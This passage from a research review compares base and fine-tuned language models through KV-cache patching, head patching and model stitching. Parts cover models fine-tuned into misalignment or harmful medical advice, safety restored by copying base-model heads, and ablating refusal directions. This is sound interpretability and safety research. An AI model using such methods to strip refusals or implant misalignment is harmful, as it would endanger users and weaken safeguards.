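Loos and Eberle sort the results into the same four outcomes:

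| | Fine-tuned model relies on its cache | Fine-tuned model does not rely on it |
|---|---|---|
| **Cache is sufficient** | German, refusal, lowercase, misalignment, endorsing false claims, step-by-step reasoning on the Qwen models | Step-by-step reasoning on Llama |
| **Cache is insufficient** | Misalignment on Qwen when the patch leaves out the last prompt token | JSON, parsing, both phonetic tasks |

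Most behaviours fall on the diagonal, where both patches locate the gain in the same place. The two exceptions are less clear examples of redundancy and joint dependence than their cells suggest. Llama already reasoned step by step at a noticeable rate before fine-tuning, so some of the reasoning that survives the reverse patch may not come from fine-tuning. Misalignment leaves the joint-dependence cell when the patch also covers the last prompt token. The missing part of the gain was in that token's cache entry, which the narrower patch had left as the base model computed it.

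The sentence-parsing task shows why a drop after a reverse patch needs checking. When the base model supplied the cache for all tokens, 17% of Qwen2.5's answers, 34% of Llama's and 41% of Qwen3.5's ended in loops that repeated a label or a closing bracket. These answers count as failures, but the model has not gone back to parsing as the base model does, so part of the measured reliance is a breakdown caused by mixing the two models. Such loops were rare elsewhere, and the answers that a language model judged for coherence averaged 97–99 out of 100.

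Loos and Eberle suggest that fine-tuning for conventions and dispositions may write something like a steering signal into the representation of the prompt, triggering behaviour the base model can already produce. This would explain why the base model needs only the cache. For example, the base model can already write German when prompted to, but a signal that only triggers existing behaviour can't give it parsing labels it has never learned. They also point out that a KV cache trained specifically to teach a capability can do so, so the result for capabilities applies to the caches ordinary fine-tuning produces and not to every possible cache.

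### The tokens that carry the change

To find which cache entries mattered, Loos and Eberle extended the patch one token at a time. They gave the receiving model a fixed answer written by the source model and compared its predictions for each next token with those of the two unpatched models. If the patch covers the first $k$ positions, the score is

$$s(k) = \frac{D_B(k)}{D_F(k) + D_B(k)}$$

where $D_B$ and $D_F$ are the average KL divergences of the patched predictions from those of the base and fine-tuned models. The score is 0 if the patched model predicts exactly as the base model does and 1 if it predicts exactly as the fine-tuned model does. Values in between are ambiguous. Divergences of 0.1 from both models and of 5 from both models each give a score of 0.5, although the second case is far from either model.

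The predictions changed abruptly at a few positions. On Qwen2.5, patching the tokens of the system prompt (the standing instructions before the user's message) had a large effect for German, lowercase writing, step-by-step reasoning and two of the three kinds of misalignment. Extending the patch through the user's message usually changed little. Also patching the template tokens between that message and the answer produced another shift, moderate for most conventions and large for dispositions.

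Qwen3.5 had no system prompt in these tests, and almost the entire shift for conventions and dispositions came from the nine template tokens just before the answer. When the patch extended to the end of the user's message, the score was still between 0.02 and 0.17 in the forward direction and between 0.98 and 1.00 in the reverse direction.

These tokens were identical in every training example, so fine-tuning could attach a behaviour to them that applied whatever the user wrote. Loos and Eberle also describe related work in which researchers gave misaligned models the base model's cache for everything before the user's question, which restored alignment. The same patch made a model trained to give terse answers write long ones again.

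### How the training recipe changes the outcome

The location of a behaviour depends on how hard the model was trained. Loos and Eberle varied the learning rate, which sets the size of each weight update, and measured how often Qwen2.5 answered in German after patches that covered all prompt tokens except the last:

| Training | German answers after forward patch | German answers after reverse patch |
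|---|---|---|
| LoRA, learning rate up to $10^{-5}$ | 78–97% | About 0% |
| LoRA, $10^{-4}$ | 78–97% | 64% |
| LoRA, $2 \times 10^{-4}$ | 78–97% | 86% |
| Full fine-tuning, $2 \times 10^{-5}$ | 72% | 92% |
| Full fine-tuning, $3 \times 10^{-5}$ | 21% | 97% |

The fine-tuned cache is sufficient to make the base model answer in German at every LoRA learning rate tested. With gentle LoRA training, the fine-tuned model also relies on that cache. At higher learning rates, the fine-tuned weights can produce German without it, so the cache and the weights are redundant. After the most aggressive full fine-tuning, the model still answers in German almost always, but most of the behaviour arises during generation and the cache carries little of it. The same behaviour in one base model thus moves through three of the four outcomes as the training changes.

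Full fine-tuning behaved much like LoRA trained at about eight times the learning rate. Fully updating only the matrices that LoRA normally adapts had the same effect, so the difference comes from the full-rank update, not from training more of the model. Raising LoRA's rank also made the model less dependent on its cache, but only at a higher learning rate. At a learning rate of $5 \times 10^{-5}$, 10–17% of answers were still in German after the reverse patch for ranks up to 8, compared with 65% for rank 512.

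The shift also appeared in other tasks. After full fine-tuning at a learning rate of $10^{-5}$, Qwen2.5 and Llama kept their conventions in 62–100% of answers when they read the base model's prompt cache, compared with 0–47% after LoRA training at the same learning rate. Misalignment remained more dependent on the cache, falling from 5–8% to at most 2% with the base model's cache. No tested LoRA learning rate made JSON extraction or sentence parsing transfer to the base model.

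The reverse patch is therefore the more sensitive of the two tests. On the LoRA models, forward patches gave almost the same result at every learning rate, so an experimenter who ran only those would have missed the change in how the models produce German.

### Why the box task fits this pattern

Tracking which object is in which box is a capability in this classification. The two groups of heads whose activations improved Llama-7B both act at the last token. The other two groups act at earlier tokens, so their outputs reach the last token only through the cache. We would expect this if the gain comes mainly from the computation that produces the answer, as it does for JSON extraction and sentence parsing.

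The agreement is only suggestive, because the copied Value Fetcher outputs also carry any improvement in how Goat processed the description. Giving Llama-7B only Goat's cache for the tokens before the last would isolate that improvement. If accuracy stayed near 0.66, the gain would require Goat's weights at the last token. If it rose to 0.82, better processing of the description would be enough to produce the gain, and the Value Fetchers might only be passing on that improvement.

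In the reverse patch, Goat would answer from Llama-7B's cache. If Goat still scored 0.82, its weights at the last token would produce the whole gain without an improved cache. The three coverage levels would give the same result because the answer is a single word, and the last prompt token's cache entry can affect only words after the first.

### Opposite imbalances at the same kind of site

Forward and reverse patches can differ sharply even with the same method, task and score. In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) copied residual-stream activations in both directions between base models and their fine-tuned versions. One task was to judge negated statements such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China". Several base models did this badly, although a simple classifier could read the correct answer from their internal activations. Fine-tuning corrected most of the errors.

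The score is $d'$, a measure from signal detection theory of how well the model's preference for "True" separates true statements from false ones. Zero means chance, and a negative value means that the model tends to rank them the wrong way round. Patching only the token positions of the statement gave these results at the layers where the forward patch worked best:

| Model | Layer | Recovered by forward patch | Removed by reverse patch |
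|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B | 12 | 82% | About 60% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 11 | 19% | Nearly all |

In Gemma, the fine-tuned model relies heavily on its own representation of the statement. Replacing that representation with the base model's lowered $d'$ from 3.42 to 0.09. But patching the fine-tuned representation into the base model (the forward patch) does little, which suggests that the gain also depends on changes elsewhere. The forward patch alone would have made the statement positions look unimportant. In OLMo 2, the forward patch accounts for more of the gain than the reverse patch does, so the base model can use most of the improved representation, while the fine-tuned model keeps part of the gain without it.

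The Gemma result is less secure because the base model gave the two answer words only 19% of its total probability. Laubrock also notes that a perfect score in the fine-tuned model can hide the effect of a reverse patch. The fine-tuned version of Apertus, another model in the study, separated every pair correctly. A patch could considerably weaken its preference for the right answers without changing their order, and $d'$ would stay at its maximum.

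From about the middle of the network onward, patching in the two directions gives much more consistent results. At layer 16, copying the fine-tuned activations at the positions after the statement raised OLMo 2's base model from 0.63 to 3.26, slightly above the fine-tuned model's 3.20. The reverse patch lowered the fine-tuned model to 1.07. In Apertus, the same patches transferred the whole difference in both directions. The prompt in this task put the question before the statement, so these positions contained only an instruction to answer in one word and the cue for the answer.

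The positions near the answer were also decisive in a task where fine-tuning reduced performance. Laubrock asked models whether German textbook summaries came from a person or an AI. At layer 16, exchanging activations at the positions after the text transferred the full decline to the base models and reversed it in the fine-tuned ones. Exchanging activations at the text's own positions changed almost nothing. But by this layer the later positions already contain information from the text, so they may carry a change that originated earlier.

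### Factual knowledge moves more easily in one direction

Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, also patched in both directions between base models and versions trained to follow instructions. They use "forward" for a patch from the base model into the instruction-trained model, which this report calls a reverse patch.

The experiment uses pairs of statements that differ only in the subject, such as "The city of Paris is in France" and "The city of Seattle is in France". After four worked examples, the model labels a statement "TRUE" or "FALSE". The experimenter patches activations from the run on the true statement into the run on the false one. The score is the logit of "TRUE" minus the logit of "FALSE", so it rises if the patched activation moves the model toward labeling the false statement "TRUE".

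Patching within each model gave almost the same map before and after training, with the subject, the object and the last token as the influential positions. For Llama-3.1-8B and its instruction-trained version, the correlation between the maps was at least 0.98 on all seven datasets. Training apparently did not change where the model stores the relevant facts.

Base-model activations almost always changed the answer when patched into the instruction-trained models, while activations patched the other way often did not. Du and colleagues conclude that training preserved the old representations of facts but also developed new ones. The paper shows the cross-model results only as heat maps, without an overall success rate, so it is hard to tell how large the difference is.

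These patches change the statement as well as the model, so they test whether one model can use the other's representation of a fact, rather than sufficiency and reliance for a fine-tuning gain. A successful reverse patch here shows that the instruction-trained model can still use the base model's activations. In the box task, where both models receive the same prompt, a reverse patch that changes nothing could mean either that the receiving model can use the copied activation or that the site has no influence. Changing the statement removes this ambiguity, because the receiving model must use the copied activation to change its answer.

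A forward patch may fail for at least two reasons. The gain may depend on other sites, or the base model may be unable to use a representation that training has changed. The study of factual knowledge makes the second reason plausible, though it can't show how often it applies to gains in other skills.

A receiving model's own errors can spoil the comparison. In one abnormal case, a fine-tuned version of Mistral-7B gave "TRUE" an average probability of 78% for false statements in one dataset. Almost any patch, even a useless one, therefore seemed to produce the answer "TRUE", and the correlation with the base model's map fell to −0.08.

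The imbalance can also be reversed. Refusal of harmful requests corresponds largely to a single direction in a model's activations. In the instruction-trained version of Llama-3.1-8B, removing its own refusal direction cut refusals from 98% to 1%, but removing the direction found in the base model left them at 95%. Training had changed how the model represents refusal, so removing the base model's direction no longer prevented it.

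### Repairing a model with heads from its base

The forum experiment on bad medical advice, introduced earlier for its search method, used a reverse patch to study a harmful change rather than a gain. The experimenter copied the activations of 17 attention heads, all in layers 12 to 19, from the base model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, into a version fine-tuned to give harmful advice.

The language model that rated the answers blind gave these verdicts on 36 medical questions that the search had not used:

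| Condition | Safe | Borderline | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 30 | 5 | 1 |
| Fine-tuned model | 3 | 4 | 29 |
| Fine-tuned model with 17 base-model heads | 27 | 8 | 1 |

The patch restored 24 of the 27 safe answers lost in fine-tuning, a removal fraction of 0.89. The fine-tuned model evidently relies on changed activations in these heads to give bad advice.

The controls support a real effect but leave some doubt about how specific it is. On multiple-choice questions, patching the 17 chosen heads moved the margin toward the safe answer by 8.0 logits, compared with 1.5 for 17 random units. But patching the same heads also moved the margin on unrelated science questions by 4.3 logits, compared with 0.2 for the random units. Accuracy on the science questions stayed at 100%, so the patch did no visible harm, but it may strengthen correct answers in general as well as remove bad medical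 advice.

The experimenter repeated the procedure on a second architecture, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The first search found only five units, because a limit tuned on Qwen excluded nearly every candidate, and copying those five barely changed the model. With a looser limit, the search found 14 units, and copying them raised the number of safe answers from 3 to 19 out of 30, compared with 24 for the base model.

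Among the 200 units that training had changed most, those with larger weight changes tended to affect the advice slightly less (rank correlation −0.167). The search did not measure individual effects for the other units, and leaving them out could have weakened the correlation.

The experimenter also claims an asymmetry: it is easy to cure the bad model and hard to corrupt the good one. The evidence for this combines two different interventions. The cure copied 17 heads, while the attempt to corrupt the base model added a single direction, computed from the average difference between the two models' activations. Tested on 15 questions, that direction gave these results:

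| Condition | Safe | Borderline | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 14 | 1 | 0 |
| Base model with the direction added | 9 | 4 | 2 |
| Base model with a random direction added | 12 | 2 | 1 |
| Fine-tuned model | 1 | 2 | 12 |
| Fine-tuned model with the direction removed | 6 | 4 | 5 |

Adding the direction reduced the number of safe answers by five, and removing it restored five. But removal had a larger effect on unsafe answers, which fell from 12 to 5, while addition raised them only from 0 to 2. With 15 questions, this is weak evidence of an asymmetry in the direction itself, and it doesn't show whether the 17 heads would behave asymmetrically.

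Copying the same 17 heads forward, from the harmful model into the base model, would test this. The experimenter did not run that test, but says its result could overturn the proposed explanation that fine-tuning left the safe behaviour in place and merely outweighed it. If the copy failed to produce the bad behaviour, the failure would still need careful interpretation, because the search chose the heads for their effect in the reverse direction. That search would favour heads the bad behaviour depends on, whether or not they can produce it alone.

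The KV-cache results make a general asymmetry less likely. Loos and Eberle also trained Qwen2.5-7B on bad medical advice, and their forward patch made the base model give misaligned answers at two thirds of the fine-tuned model's rate. They used a different training set-up and tested general questions instead of medical ones, but their result shows that copied activations can produce this kind of behaviour.

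The 17-head result is exploratory because it comes from one training run for each of two models and a few dozen questions, with a language model as the judge and no check by clinicians. The rise from 3 to 27 safe answers is large enough to make it credible that the Qwen model relies on those heads. No one has tested whether those heads are also enough to make the base model give bad advice.

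## Whether a late-layer gain needs the earlier fine-tuned layers

*Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* (2026) compared pretrained models with their fine-tuned versions layer by layer. For every model and task, the internal states differed most in roughly the last tenth of the layers. But the residual stream carries every earlier change into those layers, so the comparison can't show where the changes began.

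Swapping layers between the fine-tuned and base models is a better test. If replacing the fine-tuned model's upper layers with the base model's removes the gain, the gain depends on the fine-tuned upper layers. But those layers might help only when they receive input from the fine-tuned layers below them. Placing them on top of the base model's lower layers tests whether they still help without that input.

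### Joining the lower part of one model to the upper part of another

Answering this takes a network assembled from two models, a technique called *model stitching*. Lenc and Vedaldi (2014), in *Understanding image representations by measuring their equivariance and equivalence*, introduced a version of it for image networks. They cut two networks in two and placed a trainable map $E$, the stitching layer, between the lower part $\phi_1$ of one and the upper part $\phi_2'$ of the other:

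$$\phi_2' \circ E \circ \phi_1$$

Training adjusts $E$ to make the joined network do the task as well as possible. If the joined network performs as well as the network that supplied the upper part, the two lower parts are interchangeable up to the map $E$. Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak (2021) later developed stitching into a general way of comparing networks in *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations*. They gave the stitching layer very little capacity so that it could align two representations but not improve the model.

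A trained map can still mislead. In *Model Stitching*, Hernandez, Dangovski and colleagues (2023) used trained maps to join small image networks and reached high accuracy even when the sending layer came much later in its network than the receiving layer did in the other. They suspect that the map finds a representation that differs from the one the receiving layer normally receives but happens to give similar results.

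Zhou and Laubrock join the base model and its fine-tuned version directly, without any map, because the two have a common origin. The lower layers of one model pass the residual stream unchanged to the upper layers of the other, which is the same as copying it between the models at every token position. A good score therefore can't come from a trained connection, but a poor score is still ambiguous because the upper layers may be unable to use states that contain the right information.

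### Four combinations of layers

Zhou cuts both models at the same layer. Let $U_B$ and $U_F$ be the states that the base and fine-tuned models produce at the cut, and let $L_B$ and $L_F$ be their upper layers. Each choice of states and upper layers gives one run:

| | Base upper layers $L_B$ | Fine-tuned upper layers $L_F$ |
|---|---|---|
| Base states $U_B$ | Unpatched base model | Reverse patch |
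| Fine-tuned states $U_F$ | Forward patch | Unpatched fine-tuned model |

A run's score, $Y(U,L)$, is the logit margin between the token the fine-tuned model prefers and the token the base model prefers.

The effect of swapping in the fine-tuned upper layers can now be measured twice, once after base states and once after fine-tuned states:

$$\Delta_B = Y(U_B, L_F) - Y(U_B, L_B)$$

$$\Delta_F = Y(U_F, L_F) - Y(U_F, L_B)$$

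Their difference is the *interaction*:

$$C = \Delta_F - \Delta_B$$

If $C$ is close to zero, the fine-tuned upper layers work about equally well on either model's states. If it is positive, they work better on the fine-tuned model's states. If it is negative, they add more when given the base model's states, which can happen when the fine-tuned lower layers already provide part of the same improvement.

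In the two-weight network with both weights doubled, $C = 2 - 1 = 1$, which is the joint part of the gain.

Patching in one direction leaves one of the four runs missing. An experimenter with both unpatched scores and a forward patch can compute $\Delta_F$ but not $\Delta_B$. With a reverse patch instead, the experimenter gets $\Delta_B$ but not $\Delta_F$. Both are needed for the interaction, which is also tied to the two fractions that measure sufficiency and reliance. For a patch at the cut, with recovery fraction $\rho$, removal fraction $\delta$ and a gap $G$ between the unpatched models,

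$$C = (\delta - \rho)\,G$$

The interaction is therefore the disagreement between the two directions, expressed in logits.

Zhou calls $C$ a measure of upstream dependence. The name matches how information flows, from the lower layers to the upper ones, but the arithmetic is symmetrical. Rearranging the four terms gives the extra effect of the fine-tuned *lower* layers when the fine-tuned upper layers follow them. A positive $C$ therefore shows that the two sets of changes work better together, but not which set contains the new skill.

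Zhou's interaction is also narrower than ordinary dependence between layers. *Functional Depth Is Learned* (2026), which studies single models, says that two layers coordinate if the earlier one's output changes what the later one computes. Zhou notes that the layers of any transformer must cooperate, but his interaction concerns only what fine-tuning changed. A change to the late layers can work equally well on the base and fine-tuned models' states, even though those layers would be useless without input from earlier ones.

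### Why the score uses the first disagreement

Zhou takes his pair of tokens from the first position where the base and fine-tuned models choose different tokens. Until then both models have written the same text, so every position in the two runs holds the same token, as copying the residual stream from one run to the other requires. At most other positions the models choose the same token, so fine-tuning has not brought a new one to the top.

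The choice also selects positions where the two models disagree, which Zhou does not treat as typical tokens. At randomly chosen later disagreements, the interaction was 56% as large as at the first. When he scored the same token pair at an earlier position, before the models disagreed, only 3% of the interaction remained. The effect is therefore concentrated where the models disagree, but it isn't limited to the first disagreement.

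He also scored the short fixed continuations described earlier. Across four instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B, the interaction grew from +1.17 at the first token to +2.71 after eight further tokens on the same prompts. With the continuations shuffled, it was +0.87, which suggests that part of the longer score doesn't depend on word order.

### Seven models trained from one base

The main comparison uses Llama-3.1-8B and seven publicly released models trained from it. Zhou cut each of them at layer 19 of 32 and used the same 1,400 prompts, covering factual questions, reasoning, conversation, formatting and safety.

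| Fine-tuned model | Interaction (logits) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenMath2 | −0.54 | −0.67 to −0.41 |
| Tulu SFT | +0.46 | +0.42 to +0.50 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill | +1.39 | +1.27 to +1.51 |
| Meta's Instruct version | +1.57 | +1.45 to +1.69 |
| Hermes-3 | +1.65 | +1.56 to +1.73 |
| Tulu DPO | +1.73 | +1.64 to +1.83 |
| Tulu Final | +2.20 | +2.09 to +2.32 |

The mathematics model OpenMath2 gave the most surprising result. On mathematics prompts, its upper layers raised the margin by 3.43 logits when they received the base model's states and by 3.28 when they received OpenMath2's own. The interaction was −0.15, with an interval that includes zero, even though the upper layers had a large effect. A large late change can therefore work on the output of lower layers that never received the mathematical training.

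Its more negative value on the mixed prompts shows that the interaction depends on the prompts as well as the model. Zhou found further evidence of this by continuing the training of Llama-3.1-8B on either computer code or biomedical text, which lowered the loss on unseen text from each field by 4.7% and 4.8%, respectively. On the mixed prompts, the two models' interactions were −0.002 and +0.018, so further training doesn't automatically make late changes depend on early ones. But on biomedical prompts, the biomedical model's interaction rose to +0.28.

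The three Tulu models are successive stages of one training process: supervised fine-tuning, then training on preferences, then reinforcement learning with answers that a program can check. Their interactions grow at each stage, but Zhou warns against reading the differences as the contribution of each kind of training. The comparison is also difficult in practice because each stage has its own disagreements with the base model, so the three values come from different tokens.

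The seven models differ in their data, training methods and amounts of training, so comparing them can't show what produces a large interaction. They all have the same architecture and starting weights, so neither can explain why the interaction is larger in some models than in others. The size of a late effect also doesn't determine how much it depends on the layers below.

OpenMath2 is also the closest of these models to Goat and FLoat, the arithmetic models in the box experiment. That experiment included neither of the stitched runs, because Prakash and colleagues copied groups of heads rather than whole layers. Placing FLoat's upper layers on Llama-7B's lower ones would show whether FLoat keeps its advantage on the box task without the fine-tuned lower layers. The OpenMath2 result makes it plausible that it would, but that result comes from a newer base model and from mathematics questions.

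### Base and instruction-tuned pairs

To test whether the pattern extends beyond Llama, Zhou compared five base models with their instruction-tuned versions on 600 prompts about conversation, formatting and safety. He split the layers of each pair at about 60% of their depth, a point he set before the combined analysis.

| Model | Interaction (logits) |
|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 8B | +1.25 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | +1.30 |
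| Qwen3 4B | +1.46 |
| OLMo 2 7B | +1.85 |
| Mistral 7B | +2.53 |
| Average | +1.68 |

On average, the instruction-tuned upper layers added 0.76 logits when they received base states, about 31% of the 2.44 they added when they received instruction-tuned states. OpenMath2's upper layers, by contrast, kept their full effect on mathematics prompts when they received base states. This ratio is useful alongside the interaction because a model with larger logit differences overall can have a larger interaction for that reason alone.

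The dependence is easier to see in the most likely token. Swapping in the instruction-tuned upper layers changed the top token about as often after base states (49% of cases) as after instruction-tuned states (53%). But the swap brought the instruction-tuned model's token to the top in only 22% of cases after base states, compared with 51% after instruction-tuned states. The upper layers therefore still had a strong effect on base states, but more than half of the changes led to a token other than the instruction-tuned model's.

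Zhou tested whether one token affects the final answer to grade-school mathematics problems. At the models' first disagreement about content, he forced either the base model's or the fine-tuned model's token, then let the fine-tuned model finish the solution. Using the fine-tuned model's token instead of the base model's raised accuracy from 71.7% to 74.9% for Meta's Instruct model and from 78.4% to 80.9% for Tulu Final, so the choice can slightly affect correctness. The test does not measure the hybrids' accuracy, because the fine-tuned model wrote the rest of each solution by itself.

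### The same answers requested in two ways

Comparing released models can't show what makes a late change depend on earlier ones, so Zhou trained pairs of LoRA models on identical answers and changed only how the answers were requested in the prompts.

Zhou trained three pairs of models on Qwen3-4B and three on Llama-3.1-8B, each pair from a different random seed, with 1,928 examples per model. Each training problem had to be answered in one of four formats: plain, as JSON, as XML, or spelled backwards. One model in each pair received ordinary instructions for the format, while the other received an invented code, such as "DAX", which always stood for the same format. Both models had the same problems, answers, number of updates and LoRA settings.

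He then measured the interaction at the first answer token, on 468 test prompts built from 117 problems he had kept out of training. For the comparison he had fixed in advance, he subtracted the interaction with familiar instructions from the interaction with codes.

| Base model | Seed | Familiar instructions | Invented codes | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 60 | +0.83 | +3.88 | +3.05 |
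| Qwen3-4B | 61 | +0.37 | +9.87 | +9.50 |
| Qwen3-4B | 62 | +1.58 | +5.71 | +4.13 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 60 | −4.55 | −2.45 | +2.09 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 61 | −6.22 | −2.50 | +3.72 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 62 | −3.82 | +2.91 | +6.73 |

The invented codes raised the interaction in all six pairs, by an average of 5.56 logits on Qwen and 4.18 on Llama. All the models learned the task, producing the requested format at least 99.8% of the time, and LoRA updates to the same base model were nearly equal in overall size. The same answers can therefore come from fine-tuned models whose early and late changes interact to different degrees.

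Zhou suggests that the fine-tuned upper layers can use the base model's states for "answer in JSON" because the base model already represents what that instruction means. The base model has no meaning for "DAX", so if the fine-tuned lower layers learn to interpret the code, the upper layers depend on them for the format. This explanation fits the shift, but the interaction can't show which parts of the network are involved, and Zhou does not claim that every new skill works this way.

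The Llama values also limit what we can call dependence. Five of the six are negative, which means the fine-tuned upper layers raised the margin more when they received base states than when they received fine-tuned ones. Perhaps the fine-tuned lower layers had already moved the model toward the right token, leaving less for the upper layers to add. The codes made the interaction less negative in two Llama pairs and positive in only one, so on Llama they mostly reduced the overlap between the early and late changes. The late changes consistently work better with the fine-tuned layers below them only on Qwen.

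The estimates are also imprecise. With three seeds per base model, the 95% intervals run from 3.1 to 9.5 logits on Qwen and from 2.1 to 6.7 on Llama. Without the large value from seed 61, the average shift on Qwen would be 3.6.

Part of the shift comes from the competing token. Zhou first chose that token separately for the two kinds of prompt, found that the choices agreed in only 2 of 468 cases, and replaced them with a shared token before combining the results. Scoring only the correct token's logit gave a shift of 4.13 on Llama, almost the same as before. On Qwen it gave 2.15, with an interval that barely excludes zero, so about 3.4 of the 5.56 logits on Qwen come from changes in the competing token's logit.

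Zhou cautions that the interaction describes local compatibility between two parts of a network at one prediction, not the total effect of fine-tuning or the behaviour of a hybrid generating text freely. The controlled result also covers only two base models and one simple task. He recommends reporting $\Delta_B$ and $C$ with $\Delta_F$ whenever a study places a gain in the late layers, because OpenMath2 and Tulu Final look alike on $\Delta_F$ alone.

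### When the change lies in lower or middle layers

Laubrock stitched models at many depths instead of one. His two main models, OLMo 2 7B and Apertus 1.5 8B, have 32 layers each, and he compared each model's base version with its supervised fine-tuned version. Fine-tuning had made both models worse at judging the authorship of textbook summaries and better at judging negated statements. The score is again $d'$, where zero means chance performance.

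At three cuts in Apertus, he reports both hybrids:

| Task and cut | Base model | Base lower, fine-tuned upper | Fine-tuned lower, base upper | Fine-tuned model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authorship, after layer 8 | 0.43 | 0.59 | −0.50 | −0.04 |
| Negation, after layer 8 | −0.87 | 4.15 | 1.21 | 4.15 |
| Negation, after layer 12 | −0.87 | 1.33 | 4.15 | 4.15 |

Fine-tuning the lowest quarter of the network caused the harm to authorship judgments. A hybrid with eight base layers at the bottom and 24 fine-tuned layers above them judged authorship at least as well as the base model. Replacing only the bottom eight layers of the base model with fine-tuned ones was enough to destroy its ability. The results for OLMo 2 were similar. Replacing the base model's first six layers with fine-tuned ones produced the full decline, while putting the first 16 base layers into the fine-tuned model restored the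 base model's performance. Laubrock also swapped only the attention blocks or only the MLP blocks of the early layers and found that both contributed.

The improvement on negated statements came from higher layers. In Apertus, fine-tuned layers 9 to 32 were enough for a perfect score, and so were fine-tuned layers 1 to 12. Both sets include layers 9 to 12, so those layers are likely to be important, though a hybrid with only those four layers fine-tuned would test this directly. In OLMo 2, the improvement remained when the first eight layers came from the base model and disappeared when the first 16 did.

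These results also show how a score with an upper limit can distort the interaction. For negation in Apertus after layer 12, the fine-tuned upper layers add 2.20 to $d'$ after base states and nothing after fine-tuned states, so $C = -2.20$. But after fine-tuned states, $d'$ is already 4.15, the highest value possible with Laubrock's 300 pairs of statements, so any further benefit from the fine-tuned upper layers would not change the score.

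The location of even a single judgment can vary with the texts used. On short chat messages, using base layers at the bottom again removed most or all of the effect of fine-tuning in both models. But eight fine-tuned layers at the bottom did not produce the effect, which appeared only with 16. The early changes were therefore necessary but not sufficient here, a joint dependence that stitching in only one direction would have missed.

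### Following the change through the prompt

Stitching exchanges the residual stream at every token. To find which tokens carry the change, Laubrock exchanged it only before, only within or only after the statement, at 12 depths. He also included two Gemma 3 models for negation. The table gives the share of the improvement that fine-tuned states transferred to the base model.

| Model (layers) | Largest share from the statement's tokens | Share from the tokens after the statement |
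|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B (32) | 82% at layer 12 | 97% at layer 16 |
| Apertus 1.5 8B (32) | 23% at layer 14 | 96% at layer 10 |
| Gemma 3 4B (34) | 19% at layer 11 | 97% at layer 20 |
| Gemma 3 12B (48) | 45% at layer 12 | 100% at layer 20 |

By about the middle of the network, the tokens after the statement carried the improvement in all four models. The models differed in earlier layers. In OLMo 2, the improvement first appeared at the statement's own tokens and then moved to later tokens. Patching the statement's tokens transferred 82% of the improvement at layer 12, 33% at layer 16 and none from layer 20 onward, while the share from the tokens after the statement rose. The final token carried most of the improvement only from layer 20.

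This is the clearest case of a gain that doesn't need fine-tuned upper layers. The base model's remaining 20 layers could use the fine-tuned representation of the statement from layer 12, even though every other token still had base states.

In Apertus, the improvement appeared mainly at the tokens after the statement, which contain the instruction to answer in one word. Gemma 3 12B showed a third pattern. At layer 16, patching the instruction and question before the statement transferred 90% of the improvement, while patching the tokens after it transferred only 9%. The caution about low answer probability in the 4B Gemma model also applies to the 12B model, whose base version gave the two answer words only 26% of the probability.

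The statement's tokens may have mattered in OLMo 2 because the question came before them, which would have let the fine-tuned model use the question to interpret the statement. To test this, Laubrock put the statement first. Its tokens then transferred none of the improvement in Apertus but still transferred up to 75% in OLMo 2, so fine-tuning had changed how OLMo 2 represents a negated statement regardless of the question.

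The models differed in another way on authorship judgments. In OLMo 2, patching the text's tokens did not transfer the decline at any depth. In Apertus, it transferred 22–46% of the decline to the base model at layers 2 to 12, and none from layer 14 upward. The instruction before the text also carried part of the change in the lower layers of both models, although in Apertus it did so consistently only when base states were patched into the fine-tuned model. From layer 14 upward, the tokens after the text carried the decline in both models.

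The tokens after a text may still carry a change that began in the text itself. Laubrock notes that exchanging the text's states at *all* layers up to a given depth would show whether they do, and that he has not done this.

### Hybrids that go beyond both models

Laubrock found many hybrids that scored outside the range between the two original models, which would not happen if each half of the network simply contributed its share of the change. On negated statements, OLMo 2 with eight base layers below fine-tuned ones reached a $d'$ of 3.76, while the fine-tuned model scored 3.20. On authorship, Apertus with eight fine-tuned layers below base ones scored −0.50, well below the fine-tuned model's −0.04. With only the bottom layer fine-tuned, the score instead rose to 0.73, above the base model's 0.43.

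The hybrid that scored −0.50 gave the two answer words only 39% of its probability, compared with 68% in the base model and 83% in the fine-tuned one. This suggests the two halves did not work well together. The hybrid's recovery fraction would be almost 200%, but that doesn't mean the first eight layers contain twice the effect of fine-tuning.

To test whether stitching disturbs these models in general, Laubrock used statements about various facts, a task that fine-tuning had hardly affected. Only 1 of 28 hybrids scored reliably outside the range of the original models on this task, compared with 10 of 36 on authorship, so stitching evidently doesn't damage every judgment. But the models were close to chance on authorship and far above it on facts, and a small disturbance can reorder answers more easily near chance. The right control, which he did not run, would be a task near chance that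 fine-tuning had left unchanged.

All these hybrids still wrote fluent text, with perplexities of 6.0 to 6.7 for Apertus and 8.2 to 9.4 for OLMo 2. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts a text, so lower is better. Fluency is therefore weak evidence that a hybrid's two parts work together as the corresponding parts of either original model do.

### Restoring only selected features

Zhou and Laubrock replace whole vectors, so their results can't show which parts of the lower layers' output the fine-tuned upper layers need. In *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) restored selected parts. They studied the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B at layer 13, the middle of the network.

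They used a *crosscoder*, which learns a common dictionary of features from both models' activations. For an input $x$, feature $j$ has one strength $f_j(x)$ but two directions, $d_j^{\text{base}}$ and $d_j^{\text{chat}}$, one for reconstructing each model's activations. If the base direction has almost no length, the feature appears to belong to the chat model alone. Examples in Gemma include features for harmful requests, false statements by the user, and questions about the model's own experiences.

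Some of these features may be artefacts. The usual training method penalises the length of the directions, which can shrink a feature's base direction to zero even though the base model uses the feature. The method can also represent one concept with a separate feature for each model. Minder and colleagues trained a second crosscoder without this penalty, keeping only the strongest features in each batch of texts, and most of its chat-only features showed neither fault in their tests.

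Next they added a chosen set $S$ of features to the base model's state,

$$h_S(x) = h^{\text{base}}(x) + \sum_{j \in S} f_j(x)\, d_j^{\text{chat}}$$

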